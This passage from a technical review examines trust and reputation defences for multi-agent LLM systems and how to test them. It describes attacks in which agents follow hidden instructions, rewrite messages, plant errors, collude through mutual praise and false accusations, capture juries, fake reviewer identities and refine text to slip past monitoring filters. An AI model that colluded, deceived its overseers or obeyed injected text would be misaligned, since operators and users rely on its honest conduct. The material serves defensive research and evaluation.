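Tests on other systems suggest that attackers who know the defence do better. *ATrust* (2026) describes a system, separate from A-Trust, that protects an agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads. The defence cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 50.19% to 3.61%. The rate rose to 8.26% when attackers used a program to refine their text, and to 12.11% when the text claimed that its sources were trustworthy. A-Trust's results against ordinary attacks are therefore a poor guide to how it would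 perform against an attacker that adapts.

An attacker also benefits from knowing when the system sets its scores. If the scores never change after a warm-up, the attacker only has to behave well until the warm-up ends.

### False accusations and mutual praise

An attacker can also misuse trust scores by lying about its peers. Colluding agents can praise each other to raise their own scores and accuse honest agents to lower theirs.

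Zhu and colleagues tested this in their game with two attackers that never helped anyone, praised each other and criticised the honest agents. With most of the eight models they tried, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The honest agents compared the reports with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused to help. But these attackers were fairly easy to expose because anyone who depended on them had a bad experience to report. If a pair treated outsiders well until the decisive moment, outsiders would have nothing bad to report before then.

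The wording of the reports seems to have helped. Agents wrote them in their own words, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the text with a single 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than with text. Agents can also describe what happened in a written report, so a reader has something to check.

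DynaTrust is more exposed to collusion because it relies on a jury. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of malicious agents could dominate the jury in one field and protect one another. Jurors also report their own confidence, which affects the weight of their votes, so dishonest jurors can gain influence by overstating it. For example, if three jurors have equal trust and two collude by claiming full confidence while the honest juror states 0.8, the pair controls 2/2.8 = 71% of the vote.

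The same pair could convict an honest agent. Heavy penalties make this easier, because a false verdict lowers an agent's trust as much as a true one. If an agent starts from a flat prior and has 20 good results, its trust falls below 0.3 after 49 false verdicts if each counts once, but after only five if each counts tenfold. An honest agent that loses trust also loses weight as a juror, so each false conviction makes the next one easier. The team suffers less harm because a replica fills the convicted agent's role, but it loses whatever the old agent remembered.

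An operator can make such lies less effective by treating an accusation as a reason to investigate. The system should lower its trust in the accused agent only after the accusation has been checked against the stored message, preferably by a judge outside the group. An accuser whose claims repeatedly fail that check should lose influence.

The system can find agents that depend on mutual praise by recalculating each agent's reputation without one peer's reports. Suppose 24 of the 30 reports about agent D are good, which gives D a reputation of 0.80, and agent E wrote 20 of the good ones. Without E's reports, only four of the remaining ten are good, and D's reputation falls to 0.40. Honest agents that often work together can produce a similar drop, so a drop justifies a closer look but not a penalty. These checks also assume that each agent has a single, stable identity, since one attacker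 with several names could supply all the praise itself.

Replacing one member of a colluding pair may not end the collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), one agent is allowed to accept its partner's work only after checking the partner's complete raw log. A limit on message length keeps the full log from arriving, so accepting the work breaks the rule. The paper reports that such collusion persists after the rewards for it end and after a new partner takes over. DynaTrust clears the memory of the agent it replaces but not the memories of its peers, so an operator should also review what those peers have recently approved.

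The choice of models affects how easily agents collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that could form a secret alliance only if both agreed. One model refused, which blocked most of the alliances the others sought. Adding such a model to a team could therefore prevent some collusion, though two willing agents could still collude directly.

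## Trust between agents from different owners

Most of the methods described so far assume that one operator runs every agent, can read its internal state and remove it, and keeps all the records. When a company's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent, neither company has that control over both agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common protocol, introduced by Google, that lets agents work together without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A company can still use A-Trust on the messages it receives, but it would need the supplier's help to use AcMAS, which reads an agent's activations.

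Each company also sees only its own dealings with the supplier's agent. To learn from other companies' experience, it needs a reliable way to check the agent's reputation. Such a reputation system requires a lasting identity for each agent, signed records of past work, a way to compare records across tasks, and a rule for how to treat new agents.

### A lasting identity

In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that tells other agents what it can do and how to reach it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists fields such as a name, a description and a set of skills, but none for past results. A client reads the card before having any reason to trust it. AG2's developer guide *Card Signing* points out that anyone who can replace the card can send the client to another host, drop a login requirement or claim skills that the agent lacks.

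Version 1.0 of the protocol lets publishers sign their cards. A blog post from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the check:

1. The client puts the card's fields into a standard order and format, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It fetches the publisher's public key from the address given with the signature.
3. It uses the key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the publisher signed it.

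A forger can sign a false agent card with their own key, and the signature will be valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the client therefore needs its own list of accepted publishers and a rule for keys that a publisher has withdrawn. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes forged cards on web domains with names that closely resemble real ones. Signing is also optional, so many cards may have no signature to check.

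ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite them. The standard adds public ratings to an agent's identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings belong to the token, so someone who buys a well-rated identity also gets its reputation. An owner can also keep the identity and replace the model behind it. Records should therefore include who owned the agent and which model it ran at the time, and clients should give less weight to results from before either changed.

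### Signed records of past work

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a client sign a receipt for each task it has checked. The receipt certifies that a particular agent completed the task to a given specification on a given date. Later clients can check the signature without contacting the earlier one. The receipts are part of a broader design for delegating work between agents, which they have not tested in experiments.

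Receipts for completed jobs don't reveal an agent's success rate, because an agent with 40 receipts may have attempted 40 jobs or 100. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also describe a permanent ledger that records failures as well as successes. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar system, also without experiments. The system stores the bulky evidence in ordinary storage and puts a short cryptographic fingerprint of it on a blockchain, so that anyone can detect later changes to the evidence.

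A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. Two agents with the same owner can sign receipts for work that never took place, and a client can report a false failure to damage a competitor. To discourage false reports, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent doing a job deposit money before it starts. The job counts as a success unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits an equal sum. If the dispute can't be settled automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. The deposits don't deter two agents that vouch for each other, since neither will challenge the other's work.

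Subcontracting makes records harder to interpret. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. B checks C's work and sends A the signed proof along with its own result. A then has to trust B's judgment of other agents' work, and B's record of doing good work is only weak evidence that it judges others' work well.

### Comparing records across tasks

An agent can raise its overall success rate by taking easy jobs. For example, an agent that succeeds at 12 of 20 hard jobs has a success rate of 60%. If it then completes 178 of 180 easy jobs, its overall rate rises to 95% (190 of 200), although it is no better at hard jobs.

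AgentReputation addresses this by keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each entry also states how strong the check was, from an automated scan of the code to an expert review that tries to break it. Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents competing to audit the security of a financial program that holds $10 million:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging tasks | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
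| Security audits | 10, success rate not given | 30, with 85% success |
| How the audits were checked | Automated scanners | Expert review |

Over all tasks, A's success rate is at least 90% and B's is 87%, so a single score would rank A higher. AgentReputation ignores the debugging tasks and ranks B higher. Even B has only 30 audits, though, which give a Beta estimate of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a true success rate of 0.75 is quite plausible.

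Chishti and colleagues rank checks by strength but don't say how much more a stronger check should count. If an expert review counted five times as much as a scan, 150 scanned audits would carry as much weight as B's 30 reviewed ones. A client can keep weaker evidence from replacing expert review by requiring a minimum number of expert-reviewed audits.

Jobs of the same type also differ in difficulty, so a client can compare an agent with others that did similar jobs. If other agents succeed at 75% of the hard jobs in the padded record and 99% of the easy ones, an average agent would have completed about 193 of the 200. The agent with the 95% success rate completed 190, so it is slightly below average. This comparison works only if enough agents have done similar jobs, which is unlikely for specialised work.

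### Newcomers and fresh identities

An agent with a bad record can register again under a new name. With a flat prior, 20 good and 30 bad results give a Beta score of 0.40, while a new identity starts at 0.50. DynaTrust would make registering again even more attractive, because it gives every new agent full trust. In an open market, a newcomer should start with no more trust than an agent that has just been caught cheating, although this can shut out honest newcomers.

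Chishti and colleagues suggest three ways to admit newcomers: requiring a larger deposit, limiting them to jobs in an isolated environment, or giving them demonstration tasks. They leave open which balance works best. Demonstration tasks test ability but not intent, so a capable agent that cheated under its old name could pass them under a new one.

A deposit can make it unprofitable for an agent to commit fraud and return under a new identity. Suppose a fraud brings in $50 and a new identity costs $0.10. If the agent then has to do 20 trial jobs that each pay $1 less than usual, it still gains $29.90. If it must also deposit $40, which it loses in 80% of frauds, the expected cost rises by $32 and the agent loses $2.10 on average. The deposit has to grow with the value of the job, which can exclude honest agents with little money.

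### False identities in a working registry

One attacker can also pose as many reviewers, which is called a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 shows how serious this can be in practice. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
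| Identities with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

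The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by setting up a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by grouping reviewers by who first sent them money. Unrelated people can have the same source, for instance if they withdrew from the same exchange, so the flagged shares may be too high. However, reviewers in the largest groups also went through many agents giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

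The ratings are hard to compare because reviewers can enter almost any number. Some use a scale of 0 to 5, others 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so a single extreme value can change it completely. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

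Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but fake reviewers could still submit many top ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs only four ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Among agents rated on such a scale, the median agent needed one rating of 100 to reach that average.

The standard's designers expect clients to choose which reviewers to count, and outside services to calculate better scores than the plain average, which was never meant to serve as a trust score. But Xiong and colleagues found that the system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but they found no working version on the main networks.

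Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence, but have not tested these changes. A median protects against one extreme rating but not against many false reviewers. At the price on Base, outvoting 1,552 honest ratings with 1,553 false ones would cost about $4.20. They also recommend requiring proof of a real interaction, although someone with two wallets could make payments between them and lose only the fees. Limiting the combined influence of reviewers funded from the same source would counter large numbers of false reviewers more directly, but an attacker could fund each wallet separately.

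On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of a false rating. This ratio counts all of an agent's recorded income, but an attacker would gain only the extra income from a better score. Xiong and colleagues also did not test whether false ratings caused anyone to lose money.

### Making fraud unprofitable

*Ev-Trust* (December 2025) tries to make honest agents earn more than dishonest ones. The client first judges whether an agent's answer is valid. The system then checks whether the agent's behaviour has changed by more than its normal variation, and includes the resulting trust in the agent's expected income. The method is based on replicator dynamics, which assumes that a strategy spreads when it earns more than average and declines when it earns less. The paper proves that cooperation is stable under certain conditions.

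Unlike the two designs above, Ev-Trust has been tested in simulations. At least 100 agents of seven behavioural types traded answers to questions from the factual benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA for 100 rounds. Compared with three other kinds of trust mechanism, Ev-Trust cut malicious agents' participation by about 60% and the rate of fraudulent service by about 50%. If the first figure is a relative reduction, a market where 30% of participants would otherwise be malicious would still have 12% malicious participants.

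Factual questions are a fairly easy test because a client can often recognise a wrong answer. A security audit that reports no problems is much harder to judge. The theory also assumes that agents care about their income in the market. An attacker who wants a client's data may accept losing that income, and an agent that loses income can return under a new name if new identities are easy to create.

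### Why trust can't replace permission

Even an accurate reputation doesn't entitle an agent to what it requests. For example, a supplier's billing agent that has sent 2,000 correct invoices might ask a customer's agent for a list of all the customer's bank accounts. Its record is good evidence that its next invoice will be correct, but not that the customer has agreed to share that list.

In their survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues trace many failures to a mismatch between trust and permission. Designers of traditional systems often treated permission as a sign of trust and assumed that a program with the right credentials would behave predictably. A language-model agent may not, because text it reads can change what it does. They therefore assess the risk of an action separately from the trust placed in the information behind it. Their system blocks a high-risk action if that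 information is poorly trusted, and requires human approval even if trust is high.

One of their examples is a web advertisement with hidden text that tells an agent to transfer $100. The agent is 90% confident that it has read the text correctly, but an unverified web page gets a source score of only 0.1, so trust in the information is 0.09. The transfer also has little to do with what the user was doing, which gives the intention a score of 0.3. With the highest risk value of 1.0, the overall score is

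0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027.

This is below the threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm. Even perfect trust scores would give only 1.0, so an action with the highest risk always needs confirmation. These numbers illustrate the rule and don't come from measurements.

Tomašev and colleagues and Chishti and colleagues both allow reputation to affect access. In AgentReputation, a highly reputable agent can get more access to data and tools. Tomašev and colleagues would let a good reputation qualify an agent for standing access only in routine, low-risk work. For high-risk work, they would grant access for a single task and, where appropriate, require human approval. This is compatible with a separate permission check if the owner of the data has decided in advance what reputable agents may see. A client's agent should then handle a request in this order:

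1. Check whether the owner has allowed this requester to take this action. If not, refuse, however good its reputation is.
2. Use trust and risk to decide whether the action needs further checks or human approval.
3. Grant only the access that the task requires, and withdraw it when the task ends.

The first check must cover both the agent making a request and the party behind it. An outsider without access to a database may persuade a trusted agent to query it for them, a weakness known as the confused deputy problem. Tomašev and colleagues limit the damage by having an agent that delegates work pass on only part of its access, such as permission to read certain rows of a table.

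They also propose withdrawing an agent's access automatically if its reputation suddenly drops. With a registry like ERC-8004, attackers could easily exploit this to shut down a competitor, since one false rating can sharply lower an agent's average. A sudden drop should therefore suspend access only if it rests on evidence that the client can verify.

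## Testing whether a trust mechanism works

A trust mechanism helps if the group gives better answers under attack than it would without the mechanism, and does nearly as well when nobody attacks. A high detection rate alone doesn't prove this. A-Trust is a useful example because He and colleagues measured detection and the group's performance with and without attacks, and published enough figures for readers to check their conclusions.

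### The experiments on A-Trust

In the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B ran the agents and also scored their messages. The chain and the complete topology had four agents each, and the tree had two parents with two children each. The groups worked on physics questions from MMLU, short programming problems (MBPP), questions that need unstated reasoning steps (StrategyQA) and 500 problems from MATH. He and colleagues ran four attacks, each on one agent:

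- Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM) intercepts and rewrites the messages between one agent and its peers. Its aim is to make the group refuse the task, so a refusal counts as a success.
- AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role prompt so that the agent adds subtle errors.
- AutoInject leaves the prompt alone and inserts errors into the agent's outgoing messages.
- NetSafe uses a prompt that makes an agent spread misinformation.

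For the last three attacks, the success rate is the share of tasks that the group gets wrong.

A-Trust had a much higher detection rate than perplexity or GPT-4o's ratings, and its rate exceeded 80% in 39 of the 48 combinations of attack, topology and dataset.

### Reading an attack success rate

In the complete topology, AiTM made the undefended group refuse 94.6% of the physics questions. A-Trust reduced this to 23.5%. That is a large improvement, but the answers that replaced refusals may be wrong, and He and colleagues don't report how many were right.

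The other three attacks need a different reading, because the group gets many tasks wrong even when nobody attacks. The useful figure is the share of the added errors that the defence undoes:

(error under attack − error under attack with the defence) / (error under attack − error without an attack or a defence).

On the same physics questions, the AutoInject attack raised the error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust brought it down to 49.1%. A-Trust removed 25.4 of the 34.9 points the attack had added, or 73%. Of the remaining 9.5 points, 3.0 come from A-Trust itself, which raises the error rate to 42.6% when nobody attacks, and the attack adds the other 6.5.

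The table averages the error rates over the three attacks that plant errors, in all twelve combinations of topology and dataset.

| Defence | Error without an attack | Error under attack | Added errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.5% | – |
| Perplexity | 38.6% | 53.6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 40.0% | 52.6% | 35% |
| A-Trust | 40.1% | 45.3% | 68% |

A-Trust and GPT-4o's ratings lowered the group's accuracy by about the same amount when there was no attack, but A-Trust undid nearly twice as much of the damage when there was one. Perplexity undid less of the damage, but it also lowered accuracy less when there was no attack.

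A-Trust prevented 44 to 83% of the added errors. The lowest figure comes from NetSafe on MATH problems in a chain, although A-Trust caught 80% of the malicious messages there. One missed message can make an answer wrong, and in a chain a dropped message may leave the next agent with nothing to work from. The detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the group's answers.

On these averages, A-Trust adds 2.2 points of error to ordinary tasks and removes 15.3 points from attacked ones. If every error does equal harm, it reduces total harm only when attackers target more than 2.2/(2.2 + 15.3), or about 13%, of tasks. This threshold would be lower if attackers concentrated on the tasks where errors do the most harm, or if they caused refusals, which A-Trust prevents more often.

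Without an attack, the undefended groups got 29 to 48% of tasks wrong, so honest agents must have sent many messages with mistakes. A-Trust made these results slightly worse in all twelve settings, although a filter that recognised mistakes in general might have improved them by dropping such messages. A-Trust may be better at recognising planted errors than honest ones, or the harm from dropping good messages may cancel out the benefit of dropping bad ones.

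He and colleagues also don't report how well a single agent does on the same tasks. If one Llama agent got 45% of the physics questions wrong, a defended group with an error rate of 49.1% under attack would do worse than that agent alone. The omission is common. In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also succeed against one agent, or that interaction might make worse, and only six of those evaluations included a run with a single agent.

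Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. In the A-Trust experiments, a refusal or a wrong final answer counts as a success. In the tests of stubborn agents by Abedini and colleagues, a success is an honest agent switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what counts as a success and whether the rate counts messages, agents or whole runs.

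An attacker can change the group's answer without persuading any other agent. In *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on debates between agents, three of five agents gave the same wrong answer and changed the final result in 28.3% of cases. But at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage therefore came from how the group combined its answers, so lowering the weight of the attackers' votes would probably help more than filtering their arguments. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) recommends measuring switches from right to wrong answers directly, since final accuracy doesn't show which way honest agents changed their answers.

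### Removal, more attackers and stronger agents

The removal rule caught every malicious agent and no honest one. It also cut the AiTM attack's success rate to 0.8–2.5%, from 14–25% with the filter alone. The lower rate depends on the length of the test, because the rule needs 20 queries before it can act. On MATH problems in the complete topology, the filter alone left a refusal rate of 19.2%, so the first 20 queries would produce about four refusals. Four refusals are 0.8% of a 500-question test, close to the reported 1.2%, but would be 4% of a 100-question test.

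Removal did much less against planted errors. It lowered the error rate by 0.9 points on average compared with filtering alone, and left it about four points higher than in a defended group that nobody had attacked. This is surprising because the attacker was probably absent for most of the test. The smaller group may have been worse at the tasks, which could be checked by testing a group that starts with one fewer agent.

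In other experiments, losing an agent has clearly harmed the group. Xu and colleagues tested five agents with specialised roles, such as finding documents and selecting evidence, on questions from HotPotQA. When the defence G-Safeguard isolated agents it flagged as suspect, the share of tasks on which the group produced any final answer fell from 96% to 68%. AcMAS, which instead steers suspect agents' activations back towards normal, kept that share at 96%.

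He and colleagues also tested A-Trust with two and three of the four agents compromised in the complete topology. On physics questions, its detection rate for AutoInject fell from 87.7% with one compromised agent to 83.8% with three, and the share of added errors it undid fell from 73% to 61%. The test was less severe than it appears, because without a defence the extra attackers raised the error rate only from 74.5% with one compromised agent to 77.4% with three.

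Another test used GPT-4o for the agents while Llama still scored the messages. A-Trust caught 79 to 89% of malicious messages, so a small model can be useful for monitoring a stronger one. A-Trust's effect on errors in the answers varied more. It undid 82% of the errors that AutoInject added on physics questions, but only 29% of those that NetSafe added on MATH. Against AutoInject on MATH, rating messages with GPT-4o caught fewer malicious messages than A-Trust (62.7% versus 82.4%) but left a slightly lower error rate (31.6% versus 32.4%).

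The test closest to real use involved MetaGPT, a software framework whose agents act as a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer. He and colleagues used GPT-4o agents and ran only the AiTM attack. A-Trust caught 84.5 to 100% of malicious messages and identified the compromised agent in every role. On one of the two task sets, each detection rate is either 90.9% or 100%, which would fit ten or eleven detections out of eleven. If the sample was that small, even perfect detection is compatible with a true rate of about 72%. He and colleagues give no false alarm rates or success rates for MetaGPT, so these results don't show whether the software got better.

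### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several claims in the text by He and colleagues are more favourable than the figures in their own tables.

| Claim in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack falls by less than 2% in every setting | It falls by more than 2 points in six of twelve settings, and by 4.1 in the worst |
| AiTM succeeds less than 25% of the time with three compromised agents | 28.4% on physics and 27.5% on MATH |
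| A-Trust lowers the success of AutoTransform and AutoInject by 30 to 60% relative to no defence | 17 to 36% |
| A-Trust flags 6.4% of harmless messages on MBPP | 6.7%, 6.9% and 8.9%, depending on the topology |
| With GPT-4o agents, A-Trust catches over 79% of messages from every attack | The lowest rate is 78.7% |

The last two differences are trivial, and none of the five changes the main finding that A-Trust reduced the damage. The understated loss of accuracy matters most because it affects every ordinary task.

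With A-Trust running, the physics error rate "without an attack" rises from 42.6% in the test with one compromised agent to 44.7% with two and 46.3% with three. This is strange, because the number of compromised agents can't matter if nobody attacks. Without A-Trust, the rate stays at 39.6% in all three tests, as it should. He and colleagues don't explain the rise. If the 46.3% figure is right, A-Trust raised the group's error rate by 6.7 percentage points in that test.

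### Repeat runs and replications

He et al. give no margins of error. In their main table of error and attack success rates, all 60 figures for MATH are multiples of 0.2%, which is what a single run on 500 questions would produce. An error rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference of one or two points between two methods on one dataset means little. The fall in refusals is far too large to be chance. When there is no attack, accuracy falls only slightly in most settings, but it falls in all twelve, which would rarely happen by chance.

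Agents can also give different results when they repeat the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, scores on 18 to 46% of tasks did not stay within one band over five runs. Evaluators who base a comparison on one run can therefore mistake an agent's ordinary variation for the effect of a defence.

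There seems to be no published independent replication of the A-Trust results. Xu and colleagues discuss A-Trust but did not run it, and the method called TAM in their results is an unrelated way of finding anomalies in graphs. Yang and colleagues list A-Trust among existing defences. *SentinelNet* (2025), a later defence, cites the work as "Attention Knows Whom to Trust", apparently an earlier title, so a search for replications should include both titles. The released dataset and code should make a replication fairly easy.

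### A test plan

An operator who wants to know whether A-Trust or a similar mechanism works on their own system could proceed as follows.

1. Measure the alternatives to a defended group. Run the same tasks with a single agent, with a group that votes without discussion, and with an undefended group, then add the defence. Test each group with and without attacks, and repeat each run several times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between error rates near 45%, two separate samples need about 1,550 questions each. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces that number.

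2. Compare methods at the same false alarm rate. Collect harmless messages from the system's own attack-free runs, including runs where the group got the answer wrong. Use half of them to set each method's threshold so that it flags 5%, check that rate on the other half, and then compare how many attacks each method catches. This would settle how much of A-Trust's lead over perplexity comes from a looser threshold.

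The harmless messages must come from the same kind of work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors for hidden instructions and found that their false alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on the output of agents' tools. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark, enough to stop 69% of the tasks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a related mistake. Its detector's false alarm rate had been measured only on sessions where memory was poisoned but a defence had stopped the attack. A new test on 4,360 ordinary sessions showed that the detector raised an alarm whenever an agent read its memory before sending a message, which is normal behaviour.

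3. Include attacks that differ from the training data. He and colleagues kept the MMLU physics questions out of A-Trust's training data, but the planted errors may still resemble the training examples. The prompt that produced faulty code for training asked for logic errors that were "clear and impactful", so subtle errors are an obvious gap. One test is to train the classifiers without one kind of fault and see whether they catch it anyway. The attacks should also vary in wording and length. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for trust between organisations, was tested with five wordings of each attack on five models, three times each, which makes 75 trials per attack. Four of the five models that judged the results were also under test, so some graded their own transcripts. Outside judges would avoid that.

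4. Add agents that are weak but honest. Replace one agent with a smaller model that makes more mistakes and writes less clearly, and give it no harmful instructions. Record how many of its correct messages the filter drops and whether the system removes it. He and colleagues ran every agent in a group on the same model, so their perfect record with honest agents says little about mixed groups. A-Trust is at particular risk here because it penalises unclear and clumsy writing even when the content is right. A test should also check whether the group does better with the weak agent than without it, since removing an agent that contributes nothing may be harmless.

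5. Let the attacker practise against the defence. A simple test, which He and colleagues did not run, gives the attacker a copy of the filter and lets it write 20 versions of each malicious message, then send the one with the lowest fault scores. If each version had an independent 15% chance of passing, at least one would pass 96% of the time. Versions of the same message tend to fail together, so the real figure may be lower. The test must also check that the chosen message still misleads the group, because a rewrite can pass the filter by becoming harmless. Another attacker should behave well until it has a good trust record.

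6. Use current models for the agents and the attacker. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o both date from 2024. Newer agents may resist more attacks on their own, which leaves less damage for a defence to undo, while a newer attacker may write more convincing messages. The operator should therefore repeat the undefended runs whenever the models change, instead of relying on old attack success rates.

7. Count the full cost. Besides the delay for each message, this includes calls to the fact verifier, work lost when the system removes an agent, and time that people spend reviewing alerts. He and colleagues don't report how often their system called its web-search verifier. The operator can express these costs and the harm from wrong answers in the same unit and calculate the total for several plausible attack rates. If 2% of 1,000 tasks face an attack that plants errors, A-Trust's average results imply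 about three fewer errors on the 20 attacked tasks and about 22 more on the other 980. At that attack rate, the filter is worth using only if an error on an attacked task does at least seven times as much harm as an ordinary one, before counting any other cost.
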